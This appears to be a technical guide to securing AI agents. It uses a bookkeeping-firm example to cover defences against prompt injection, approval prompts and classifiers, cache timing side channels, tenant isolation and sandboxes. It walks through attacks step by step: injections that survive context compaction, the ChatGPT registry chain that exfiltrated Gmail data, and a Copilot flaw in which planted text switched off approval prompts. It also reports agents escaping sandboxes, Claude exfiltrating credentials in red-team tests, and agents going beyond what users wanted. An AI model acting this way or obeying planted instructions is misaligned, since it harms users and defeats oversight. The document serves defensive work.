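| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 16.07% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 65.0 | 25.3 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.28% | 0.28% | 0.62% | 87.7 | 71.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.91% | 0.21% | 0.63% | 79.0 | 49.4 | 67.1 |

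SARA gave similar protection to CaMeL and lost much less usefulness, but it used about twice as many input tokens as the undefended agent. CaMeL's scores on AgentDyn are puzzling, because Ma and colleagues had found that it completed none of their 60 tasks there. Comparisons between such systems evidently depend a lot on how each team sets them up.

In further tests with GPT-4o-mini, switching off SARA's veto on individual arguments let attacks succeed about 2.5 per cent of the time on AgentDojo and 2.7 per cent on AgentDyn. These attacks used the right kind of action but changed a detail such as the recipient. Removing the record of earlier successful calls did not increase the attack success rate, but the agent's task completion rate under attack fell by 10 to 13 percentage points, because the agent could no longer justify using the identifiers it had found.

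All the attacks used four standard wordings, and nobody adapted them to SARA. An adaptive attacker would probably target the probe first, because the full checks run only after the probe detects text that urges an action. A forged invoice that states a new account number contains no such text. If the probe classifies the invoice as ordinary data, SARA may never review the payment, so the furniture maker would still need its supplier list.

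### When a summary replaces the user's words

When a long session fills the model's context, the harness compacts it by having a model summarize the earlier turns, and the session continues from that summary. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and the harness inserted the summary as a user message every time. The code of eight other harnesses does the same.

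Tools like Progent take the user's request from the latest user message, which after compaction is the summary. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. The agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent writes its next policy from that summary, and the only transfer it permits is the payment to the attacker.

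When GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, 31 of 100 attacks succeeded after compaction with Progent, almost as many as the 33 that succeeded without Progent. In these tests, Progent wrote a policy for each request. A policy fixed at the start of the session would not be affected by the summary, but it would block most of the user's later tasks.

Stronger models flagged injected instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. They did much worse with false data. In one test, the user stated the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different number but no instructions. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies written from the user's own words never allowed payment to the attacker's account, but policies written from the summary allowed it in 290 of 320 cases, and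 in 59 per cent of cases when GPT-5.5 wrote the policy.

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on what any better summary could achieve. Let *p*L be the probability that a policy allows the account in a document when a legitimate sender wrote the document, and *p*A the probability when an attacker did. If the software that writes the policy sees only text, with no reliable record of who wrote which part, then

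*p*L − *p*A ≤ TV(*P*L, *P*A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the texts the software would read in the two cases. It is 0 if the texts follow the same distribution and 1 if no text could appear in both cases. If an attacker copies genuine notices perfectly, the distance is 0, and the software must allow the false account as often as a real one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had reached a similar conclusion about assistants that cannot check a claim.

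The proposed fix lets the agent keep the summary but gives the policy writer only what the user typed. The harness tags each user message on arrival with a cryptographic code that only the harness can produce, and copies the message unchanged through every compaction. Before Progent writes a policy, a program checks that all the messages are present, genuine and in order. This stops an attacker from replaying an old request or dropping a cancellation. If a check fails, the new policy permits nothing.

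In 40 attacked sessions, 7 attacks succeeded when both the agent and Progent read the summary as a user message, and the agent completed 9 tasks. With the fix, no attacks succeeded, although the agent still read the summary, and it completed 13 tasks. It completed 19 when the harness presented the summary as a tool result, and 27 without compaction. The checks take less than half a millisecond.

In October 2026, OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex, so that the model reviewing Codex's actions attributes summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues found that a filter of this kind works as well as theirs inside a single process, but accepts forged user messages if the history passes through a file the agent can edit. Neither fix helps a user who says "pay whatever the notice says", because that instruction allows the account number to come from the notice.

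### Approval by a person

Approval is a second decision on a call that the policy has already allowed. The harness holds the call until a person or another model approves it. The approval has to cover the exact values in the call. If the clerk approves a payment of $1,250 to the account ending 4471, the harness should cancel the approval if the model then changes either number.

A person can use information that is not in the assistant's context. The clerk may know that the timber supplier closed last month, or can phone to check a new account number. A person can also catch both attacks and honest mistakes before an irreversible action goes through. The Frontier Model Forum therefore calls human oversight a core safeguard, but warns that people who passively click through approval prompts may create an "illusion of oversight".

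The best evidence comes from Claude Code, which used to ask before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone is not alarming. But by June 2026, 62 per cent of users had either bypassed permissions or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

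Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

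The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a clerk with access to the firm's bank account. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. But low stakes don't explain why people got worse as the session went on, although the people who clicked fastest may also have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts. Human review added very little to the automatic check in this experiment. People caught only 6 commands that auto mode had missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

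People pay more attention to some questions than to others. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them. This suggests that they read the plans, though it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because a user may reject a harmless plan just because another approach is better. The bookkeeping company could let its policy handle routine bills and show the clerk a single list of exceptions, including new accounts and unusually large amounts, before each payment run. Fifty separate prompts would probably get less attention.

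### Approval by a classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automatic check. Some read-only tools and edits to files inside the project skip this check. For other actions, a model makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the call again with step-by-step reasoning. The model sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Leaving out tool results keeps planted text from reaching it directly, and leaving out the agent's explanations keeps a misguided agent from persuading it to allow an action.

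On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff, the first step alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4 per cent. But adding the second step raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two steps together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the two steps together missed 5.7 per cent.

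In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. A bookkeeping assistant could similarly treat "pay what is due" as permission to add a new supplier. Anthropic could not fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions without losing more than it gained.

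The company has since improved the check. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, attacked it for two weeks, and after changes the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that early auto mode missed 81 per cent of dangerous actions across 128 scenarios in a separate stress test. Those scenarios were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had permitted, which is where the classifier is weakest. Many of the risky changes were also made through file edits that the classifier never examined.

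When the check blocks an action, Claude normally looks for a safer way to finish the task, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude asks the user. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with auto mode.

### Tools and settings that change

Approving a tool gives little protection if its supplier can change it afterwards. A tool's description enters the model's context before the first call, so a malicious supplier can put instructions in it. The code behind the tool can change too. Progent and similar systems also read tool descriptions when writing a policy. In one test by Fei and colleagues, the attacker registered a tool that seemed to suit the agent's work. Even when the summary did not mention this tool, Progent's policy permitted it in 4 of 63 cases.

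When the company approves a tool, the harness can store a hash of the tool's description and argument list, and suspend the tool if the hash changes. This check would not detect a change in the code on the supplier's server, so the tool should also have little access of its own. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers offer directories of vetted tools and test any others in a sandbox before giving them real data.

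ClawGuard inspects each skill, a package of instructions and scripts, before its first use and whenever its contents change. Zhao and colleagues found that it raised the share of attacks stopped from 56.67 to 86.67 per cent on a benchmark of malicious skills, and from 62.10 to 89.50 per cent on one of poisoned tool descriptions. More than a tenth of the attacks on each benchmark still worked. Malicious skills are hard to detect because the agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill.

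An assistant that can edit its own permission settings can remove any rule stored there. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-53773, which Microsoft patched in August 2025. Planted text could make Copilot turn off approval prompts by adding a line to a settings file, and Copilot could then run commands without asking. Under auto mode's default rules, the classifier should block an agent that tries to change its own permissions. Keeping the settings where the assistant has no write access is safer.

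The bookkeeping company's payment policy accepts any account on the supplier list, so permission to edit the list is also permission to change who can be paid. If the assistant can add suppliers while it enters invoices, an attacker can use a forged invoice to get their own account added to the list and then request a payment that passes every check. The company should therefore let only a person add or change a supplier's account, using a screen the assistant cannot operate.

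### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after using one of its own AI tools in the attack. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that Binance's account of the theft includes a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attackers used the AI tool on 20 October to help them reach two more engineers' computers.

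Binance's co-chief executive, He Yi, has since said that the theft might be linked to overly broad access granted when the exchange introduced internal AI tools, according to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026). EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that she said Binance had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push and would now limit staff to the information their jobs require. The final technical cause was still unknown at the end of November. Her statements leave open whether the AI tool itself or the employees who used it had too much access.

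Commentators disagree about how much the AI mattered. In the headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blames staff who let AI write code for them. Segal thinks the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's own AI. The other steps included a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and he says "none of it required a model".

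Segal's list suggests that narrower permissions for the AI tool might have delayed the attackers but not stopped them, since they had already entered two computers by other means. The deployment permission was probably the more important weakness. Restricting it would have hindered the attackers whether or not they used the AI tool to reach the engineers' computers.

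## Keeping customers apart

A payment policy limits what the assistant may do with the furniture maker's money and records. The bookkeeping company must also keep those records private from its other 499 clients, some of which compete with the furniture maker and would like to know what it pays for timber. Tenant isolation means nothing one customer does can reveal or change another customer's data.

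Keeping customers apart differs from controlling access among one customer's users. The furniture maker decides whether its clerk may see the directors' salaries, and it can change that decision. It has no say over access to a rival's books, and the bookkeeping company normally has no reason to share them. Software can therefore enforce the boundary between firms as a fixed rule, without knowing what the clerk asked for or why. The bookkeeping company needs both protections, because a search limited to the furniture maker's files can still show the clerk the salaries.

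Information can also leak indirectly. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, apply a strict test in which everything a customer can observe, including response times, bills and rejected requests, must follow the same probability distribution whether or not another customer has sent a given text. An assistant that never showed a furniture maker's files to a rival would still fail this test if those files made the rival's answers arrive sooner.

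### Where tenants meet

Giving each client its own servers and its own copy of the model would prevent most leaks, but it would cost far more than a small firm pays for bookkeeping. The clients therefore share most of the system, and each shared part needs its own way to keep their data separate.

| Shared part | How one firm's data could reach another | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | A rival's invoice appears among the search results | Separate indexes, or a filter by firm |
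| Memory | The harness adds one firm's saved note to another's context | Store and fetch notes by firm |
| Prompt cache | Response times show what text others have sent | Separate cache entries by firm |
| Fine-tuned weights | The model repeats figures from another firm's ledger | Leave client data out, or train extra weights for each firm |
| Logs | A support tool shows one firm another's conversations | Label entries by firm and check every query |
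| Tool connections | A connection opened for one firm serves another | Reset the connection before each request |
| Code containers | Code leaves data where another firm's code can read it | New containers, with no shared place to write |

Fine-tuned weights are the hardest part of an assistant to divide between customers. If a company trains one model on every client's ledger, no software can trace each weight to a particular client's data afterwards, so the company can't filter out that data when a rival asks a question. The company can avoid this by training a separate set of extra weights for each client, provided that the server loads each set only for that client's requests.

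Tool connections can also expose one customer's data to another. Servers often keep database connections open and reuse them, because logging in takes time. If the harness leaves a connection set to the furniture maker and then uses it for the rival's next request, the database returns the furniture maker's records without reporting any error.

### One search index or 500

The company can give each firm its own index of stored passages, or it can put every firm's passages in one index and filter them by firm, either before or after searching for the passages nearest to the clerk's question.

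| Design | What a mistake exposes | Cost | Quality of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | One other firm, if the software opens the wrong index | 500 indexes to store, back up and rebuild | Good |
| One index, filtered before the search | Any firm, if the filter is missing | Low | Good, if the database copes with narrow filters |
| One index, filtered after the search | Any firm, if the filter is missing | Low, unless the software fetches thousands of extra passages | Very poor with many tenants |

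Suppose each firm has 2,000 passages, so that a shared index holds a million. Suppose also that the firms' passages are evenly mixed, so that any passage near the question is equally likely to belong to any firm. The software fetches the ten nearest and then removes those of other firms. On average,

10 × 1/500 = 0.02

of the ten belong to the furniture maker. The chance that none do is (499/500)¹⁰, or about 98 per cent, so the clerk nearly always gets an empty result. To find ten of the firm's own passages on average, the software would have to fetch 5,000 and throw away 4,990.

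If a programmer forgets the filter, the same search puts an average of 9.98 passages from other firms into the context. The clerk may not notice, because the model writes a fluent answer from whatever it receives.

Real data would not be so evenly mixed. A question that names the timber supplier will match the furniture maker's own invoices more closely than a dentist's. But the closest matches from other firms will come from those in the same trade with the same suppliers, which also have the most to gain from a leak.

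Filtering before the search solves the problem of empty results, because the software searches only the furniture maker's 2,000 passages. But many databases find near neighbours by following links between similar passages, and a filter that rules out 499 passages in every 500 can leave few links to follow, so the search misses good matches. With only 2,000 passages, the database can instead compare the question with every one.

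A separate index for each firm can't return another firm's passages because it doesn't contain any. If each index also requires its own credential, trying to open the wrong one produces an error. Separate indexes take more work to maintain, since changing the embedding model means rebuilding all 500. The bookkeeping company could reasonably use one filtered index for most clients and separate ones for those with unusually sensitive books.

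With a shared index, the database should enforce the rule by returning nothing to any query that doesn't include a firm's identity. If a developer forgets a filter, the search then comes back empty and somebody will report it. The database should apply the same rule to writes, because a client that could store a passage under the furniture maker's name could plant instructions in that firm's search results.

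### Taking the firm's identity from the login

A filter is only as good as the identity it receives. A careless design lets the model supply it:

```
Unsafe: the model names the firm
    search(firm="F-212", query="timber invoices")

Safe: the model writes only the query
    search(query="timber invoices")
    harness adds: firm = login.firm
```

In the unsafe version, an attacker could hide text in an invoice that makes the model search firm F-213. The filter would then work as designed and return F-213's invoices to the wrong client. The model could also miscopy the firm number without an attack. In the safe version, the tool has no argument for the firm. The harness adds the identity from the authenticated session, as it does for the credential broker, so nothing in the context can alter it.

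Some work, such as the weekly payment run, starts without a login. For that run, the harness should store the firm's identity when the clerk sets it up and use that identity every time. One accountant at the bookkeeping company may serve a dozen clients, so the harness should start a new session with an empty context whenever the accountant changes firm. Even if the search for the second firm is filtered correctly, the first firm's records remain in the old conversation.

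### What a fast answer can reveal

Before a model writes its first word, it computes numbers called keys and values for every token in the context. The server can store them in a key-value (KV) cache. If a later request starts with the same text, the server reuses them and computes only the rest, so the answer begins sooner. Customers can also pay less. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI took 90 per cent off the price of cached input for its GPT-5 models.

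If customers share the cache, faster responses can reveal what others have sent. Suppose the rival obtains a supplier's draft contract and wants to know whether the furniture maker is considering it. The rival sends the contract to the assistant, and a quick answer suggests that another customer has recently sent the same text. The text has to match continuously from the first token, so a firm's name placed before the contract would spoil the test.

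Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, checked 17 commercial providers for this kind of sharing in September and October 2024. One test account, the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account, the attacker, sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent but a different ending, and the team measured the time to the first token. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for entirely new prompts, and reported caching only if a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

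The audit found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated users. OpenAI was among the seven, but only for an embedding model. For their chat models, OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within an organisation, as their documentation said. Gu and colleagues reported the findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations.

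The researchers could not reconstruct a prompt they did not already know. One wrong token ends the match, so an attacker has to guess every token correctly. Each guess also enters the cache, so a second measurement may detect the attacker's own text. Timing worked consistently for prompts above about 1,000 tokens, but was unreliable for short prompts and no better than chance for very short ones.

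### One provider account for many customers

A provider that separates its customers' caches treats the bookkeeping company as one customer. If the company sends all 500 clients' requests through one account, those clients still share a cache.

Fahey found cached text being shared between customers' accounts at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers. In late 2025, Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks with pairs of accounts. The tests found no sharing when the accounts called the providers directly, but found it at all three when requests used OpenRouter's own credentials. One account found another's cached text in every test at Groq and in 4.8 per cent of tests at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when each OpenRouter customer used their own provider key.

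Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, looked for the cause in five open-source gateways, which forward customers' requests to providers. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. When customers shared a credential, all five let one customer detect another's cached text at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The providers report how many input tokens came from the cache, so the researchers did not need to time responses. On OpenRouter, they found cache reads across accounts for 12 of the 28 model labels they tested.

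Their basic test takes four requests, and the bookkeeping company could run it with two demonstration clients, A and B:

| Request | Cached tokens if the cache leaks | Cached tokens if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A sends a long new text | None | None |
| B sends the same text | Many | None |
| A repeats the text | Many | Many |
| B sends an unrelated text | None | None |

A's repeat confirms that caching works. Without it, a zero count for B might only mean that the provider had stored nothing. B's unrelated text shows that the counter does not report a match for everything.

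On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues also recovered eight consecutive positions of a planted text without access to it, which Gu and colleagues had been unable to do. Reading a document the attacker has never seen is still much harder than confirming one they already have. The eight positions together held only 16 bits of information, and the method needs precise counts, stable routing and a budget for many guesses.

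Some businesses have too many clients to give each one a separate provider account. Anthropic separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, but allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation. The bookkeeping company would have to put an average of five clients in each workspace. OpenAI separates caches only by organisation. A company that cannot get a separate cache for each client has to separate them in its own requests.

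### Why slowing the answers down does not help

Gu and colleagues suggested that a provider could keep one shared cache and delay fast answers to look like slow ones, which would still save computing power. Sun and Xiao show that the time saved appears elsewhere.

A model server processes requests in steps, each with a token limit, and starts a new step as soon as the last one ends. If part of a request is in the cache, the server skips that work, and every request waiting behind it moves forward. On an idle server, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests in the queue finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker can test whether a guess is in the cache by sending short requests before and after it and counting the steps in which the short ones finish. Delaying the answer to the guess doesn't prevent this, because the attacker is measuring the other requests.

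Sun and Xiao tested this while replaying real traffic on a server running vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the chance of the same answer when it is not. The advantage ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. When the server was at up to half its capacity, a single attempt on a text of at least 256 tokens had an advantage of 0.98 or more.

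*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) combined several defences, including random delays that vary by about 20 milliseconds. Against Sun and Xiao's attack, those delays left the attacker's advantage above 0.98 for most text lengths. Cutting it to 0.1 on an idle server required adding an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to every response, which would cancel the benefit of the cache.

The attack could also reveal which passages an assistant had retrieved. A simulated victim asked questions of an assistant that searched 48 Wikipedia articles, and the attacker had to pick which of four passages the assistant had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97 per cent of the time on an idle server and 85 per cent at half capacity, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. At the bookkeeping company, the passages would be invoices and contracts.

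These experiments gave the attacker some help. In the retrieval test, the attacker knew when the victim had asked. For a text of 1,024 tokens on a busy server, the method needs about 50 requests in less than a tenth of a second. A person typing into a chat window could not send them that fast, but a client with programmatic access might. Rare matches are also hard to confirm. If one candidate text in 1,000 is really in the cache, a false-alarm rate of 0.61 per cent, the highest consistent with the tests, produces about six false alarms for each true match, so only 14 per cent of positive results would be right.

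Better delays cannot make a shared cache both private and noticeably faster for customers, because any speed-up a customer can notice also leaks information about other customers' text. Sun and Xiao prove that if a provider allows leakage of at most ε, one customer's benefit from text sent by *k* others is at most of order *k*ε. If the provider allows no leakage, only the provider can benefit from sharing the cache.

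### What separate caches cost

Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches for customers who should not learn about each other. vLLM can do this with a salt, an extra value that the deployer chooses for each firm. The program divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and stores each block's numbers under a label:

label₁ = hash(salt, block₁)

labelᵢ = hash(labelᵢ₋₁, blockᵢ)

Each label depends on the one before it, so changing the salt changes every label. Two firms with different salts therefore get different labels for identical text. In 1,000 simulated trials, Addagada found that salting accounted for all of the reduction in successful attacks, and that the other defences produced no measurable further reduction.

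The added cost of separate caches depends on how many requests each firm sends before its cached text expires. Suppose every request to the bookkeeping assistant begins with the same instructions and tool descriptions, which cost 1 unit to process when new and 0.1 when cached. If each of the 500 firms sends 50 requests before the text expires, a shared cache processes this opening in full once and separate caches do so 500 times. The totals are about 2,501 and 2,950 units, so separate caches cost 18 per cent more. If each firm sends only two requests, the totals are about 101 and 550 units.

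The company can avoid most of this cost by sharing only the opening, which contains nothing private. Its harness can insert a code unique to each firm after the opening and before any client data. Two firms' requests then match only up to the code, and a client cannot remove the code because the harness adds it. Sun and colleagues modelled a split at this point and found that it raised costs by only 1.7 to 2.5 per cent. A rival could still detect that somebody had used the assistant recently, but that is hardly sensitive information.

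The harness has to add the code on every route to a model, including retries and backup providers. In the gateways Sun and colleagues studied, a second gateway further along the route could overwrite the customer's identity and reopen the leak the first had closed.

### The shared package registry in ChatGPT

In September 2026, the security company Check Point revealed that two ChatGPT accounts could exchange data through a service that OpenAI used to install software. ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated environments that it creates for jobs such as analysing a file. OpenAI had blocked these containers from reaching the internet directly and from communicating with other accounts' containers. They still needed Python packages and other software, so OpenAI let them download these from an internal JFrog Artifactory registry, which stores copies of public packages.

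Divya (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* that a container's credentials permitted downloads and also let it attach properties, which are short pieces of descriptive data, to a stored package and read the properties already there. A container in one account could write text into a property, and a container in another account could read it moments later. Larger data could be sent in pieces. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point describing the result as "a shared clipboard between containers".

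Isolation failed inside the registry, which accepted data from every account and made it visible to all of them. The direct barriers worked, since neither container connected to the other or to the internet, and the attacker never logged in to the victim's account.

Reading another person's email required more than this channel, because a container in the attacker's account had no access to the victim's data. The attacker also had to make the victim's ChatGPT obey a planted instruction. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else had configured. The victim must also have connected something worth stealing. Check Point's demonstration used Gmail and went as follows:

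1. The attacker's container writes a command into a property of a stored package.
2. The victim opens the shared conversation and asks an ordinary question.
3. The planted instruction makes ChatGPT read the property and follow the command.
4. ChatGPT fetches data from the victim's Gmail and writes it into another property.
5. The attacker's container reads that property, while the victim sees a normal answer.

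The only sign was a "Talked to Gmail" label, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail. Because the command was stored in the registry, the attacker could plant the instruction first and choose what to ask for later. OpenAI's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts, might have let the victim refuse.

OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the registry out of service, and the channel no longer worked when Check Point published its report. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) adds Check Point's claim that the same internal service was behind a later break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Check Point also claims that it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the break-in.

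The containers only needed to download packages, so read-only credentials would have closed this channel. The bookkeeping company can look for similar channels before an attacker does. An engineer can try to write a marker from a test client's container to every service that container can reach, then search for the marker from a second client's container.

A read-only registry could still leak a little data between accounts if it cached each package on first request, because a package that another account had already fetched would arrive sooner. An assistant following a planted instruction could use this timing difference to send one bit per package, so a 2,000-character email, at eight bits per character, would need about 16,000 packages.

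## Running code in a sandbox

Both containers in the ChatGPT registry case worked as designed, but data still passed between them through a shared service. The bookkeeping assistant needs a container or something similar because it writes Python to reconcile a firm's figures and runs the code before anyone reads it. The harness can check a payment call's few values against a policy, but twenty lines of Python can delete files, start other programs and contact any server the machine can reach, so the limits have to apply to the running program.

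### What a sandbox restricts

To open a file or a network connection, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the central part of the operating system. A sandbox makes some of these requests fail. It can also stop a program that runs for too long or uses too much memory. For the furniture maker's reconciliation, the company might set these limits:

| Resource | Limit |
|---|---|
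| Files | Read the ledger export and the bank statement, write to one output folder |
| Network | None |
| Processes | No view of other programs, and no way to stop them |
| System calls | Refuse those the job never needs, such as attaching a disk |
| Time | 60 seconds |
| Memory | One gigabyte |

These controls are deterministic because the operating system applies them regardless of what the model wrote. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, the boundary holds even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

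A sandbox cannot separate harmful uses of a permitted action from useful ones. The script has to write its results to the output folder, so it can also write false results there. If planted text makes the model leave out one supplier's unpaid bills, the clerk gets a wrong reconciliation even though the script stays within every limit in the table.

### Four kinds of boundary

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the code can reach. The lightest kind restricts an ordinary process. macOS includes a framework for this called Seatbelt, and Linux users can install bubblewrap. The code still makes its system calls to the host's kernel, which blocks the forbidden ones.

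A container gives the code its own files and process list, but all containers on a machine share one kernel. Google's gVisor adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It handles most system calls itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the host. A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. Amazon's Firecracker keeps virtual machines small by simulating very few devices.

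| Boundary | What an attacker inside has to break | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The host's kernel, or a gap in the rules | Very little delay |
| Container | The host's kernel, or a mistake in the container's settings | Starting the container |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then the host's | Slower system calls, especially for files |
| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor or its simulated devices | Starting a second kernel, and some memory |

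Young and colleagues found in *The True Cost of Containing* (2019) that system calls took 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container, and opening a file took 216 times as long. gVisor has changed a lot since then. Even with that overhead, a script that opens two spreadsheets would hardly slow down, but unpacking a software package with thousands of files might take noticeably longer. Agache and colleagues at Amazon reported in *Firecracker* (2020) that a small virtual machine starts running programs in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory. That delay is short compared with the time a model takes to write the script, so the bookkeeping company could start a new machine for every run. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated computing such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users who must not share data.

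Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three of these boundaries in use. The company runs code for claude.ai in gVisor containers, uses a restricted process for Claude Code, and gives Claude Cowork, its desktop assistant for office work, a full virtual machine. Anthropic based the choice partly on who the users are, since a programmer can usually judge a shell command before approving it, while an office worker shouldn't have to. At first Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't explain the error. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside.

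OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments and reached other systems. *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure in July.

### Why file and network limits need each other

An invoice might contain planted text that makes the assistant write a malicious script. If the sandbox restricts only file access, the script can still read the ledger, which the assistant needs for reconciliation, and send it to the attacker's server.

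If the sandbox limits only the network, the script cannot contact the attacker, but it can delete the firm's records or read another client's files. It may also get around the network limit by adding a line to a file that another program runs automatically, such as the start-up file a command shell reads when it opens. The next time an engineer opens a shell outside the sandbox, the line runs with the engineer's network access and sends the ledger to the attacker. Anthropic warns of this in its documentation and blocks sandboxed commands from writing to its own settings and to shell start-up files in the project folder.

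In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code and asked for help running it. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to read the file holding the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and post the contents to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that look for a conflict with the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the user had supplied the instruction. A sandbox that either hid the credentials file or blocked the outside address would have stopped the theft.

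Even if a sandbox can reach only approved network destinations, an attacker can still steal data by supplying a key to their own account at one of them. This happened with Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher put a file in a Cowork folder with hidden instructions and an attacker's Anthropic key, and Claude uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. Anthropic now runs a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes only requests carrying that machine's own session token. Anthropic notes that the hypervisor and gVisor had held up in all its products, and that the part that failed was a proxy it had written itself.

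### Defaults in current products

The table gives the default limits on code that each product runs. Most come from the companies' documentation. The limits for ChatGPT Work (a version of ChatGPT for longer tasks) and for claude.ai's network access come from news.baeke.info (2026), which summarises tests Willison ran in August.

| Product | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, sandbox off (default) | Whatever the user can reach | Open |
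| Claude Code, sandbox on | Reads most of the computer, writes to the project and a temporary folder | Asks about each new domain |
| Codex on the user's computer | Writes to the project and temporary folders | Off |
| Codex in the cloud | Isolated from the user's computer | On during set-up, then off |
| ChatGPT data analysis | Files supplied to the session | Off |
| ChatGPT Work in the cloud | Its own container | Apparently open to every domain |
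| claude.ai | Temporary files for one session | A short list of domains |

Claude Code and Codex use much the same operating-system features for sandboxing but have different defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that Codex applies from the start, with three project folders kept read-only because they hold version history and the agent's settings. A Claude Code user has to turn the sandbox on. Even then, if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless an administrator has changed that setting. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex on macOS refuses to run a command whose limits it cannot enforce. Refusing is safer because a user who has asked for a sandbox may not notice that it is missing.

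The weak point in Claude Code's default sandbox settings is that a command can read most of the computer, including files of passwords and keys, because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to hide. Users can list their own credentials to hide, or have the sandbox give commands placeholders instead of the real keys.

The sandbox also leaves out much of what an agent does. In Claude Code, it covers shell commands and any programs they start. Claude's own file and web tools follow permission rules instead, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. MCP servers are outside Codex's permission profiles too. A user can run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine to put these parts inside one boundary. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of putting an MCP server inside the sandbox.

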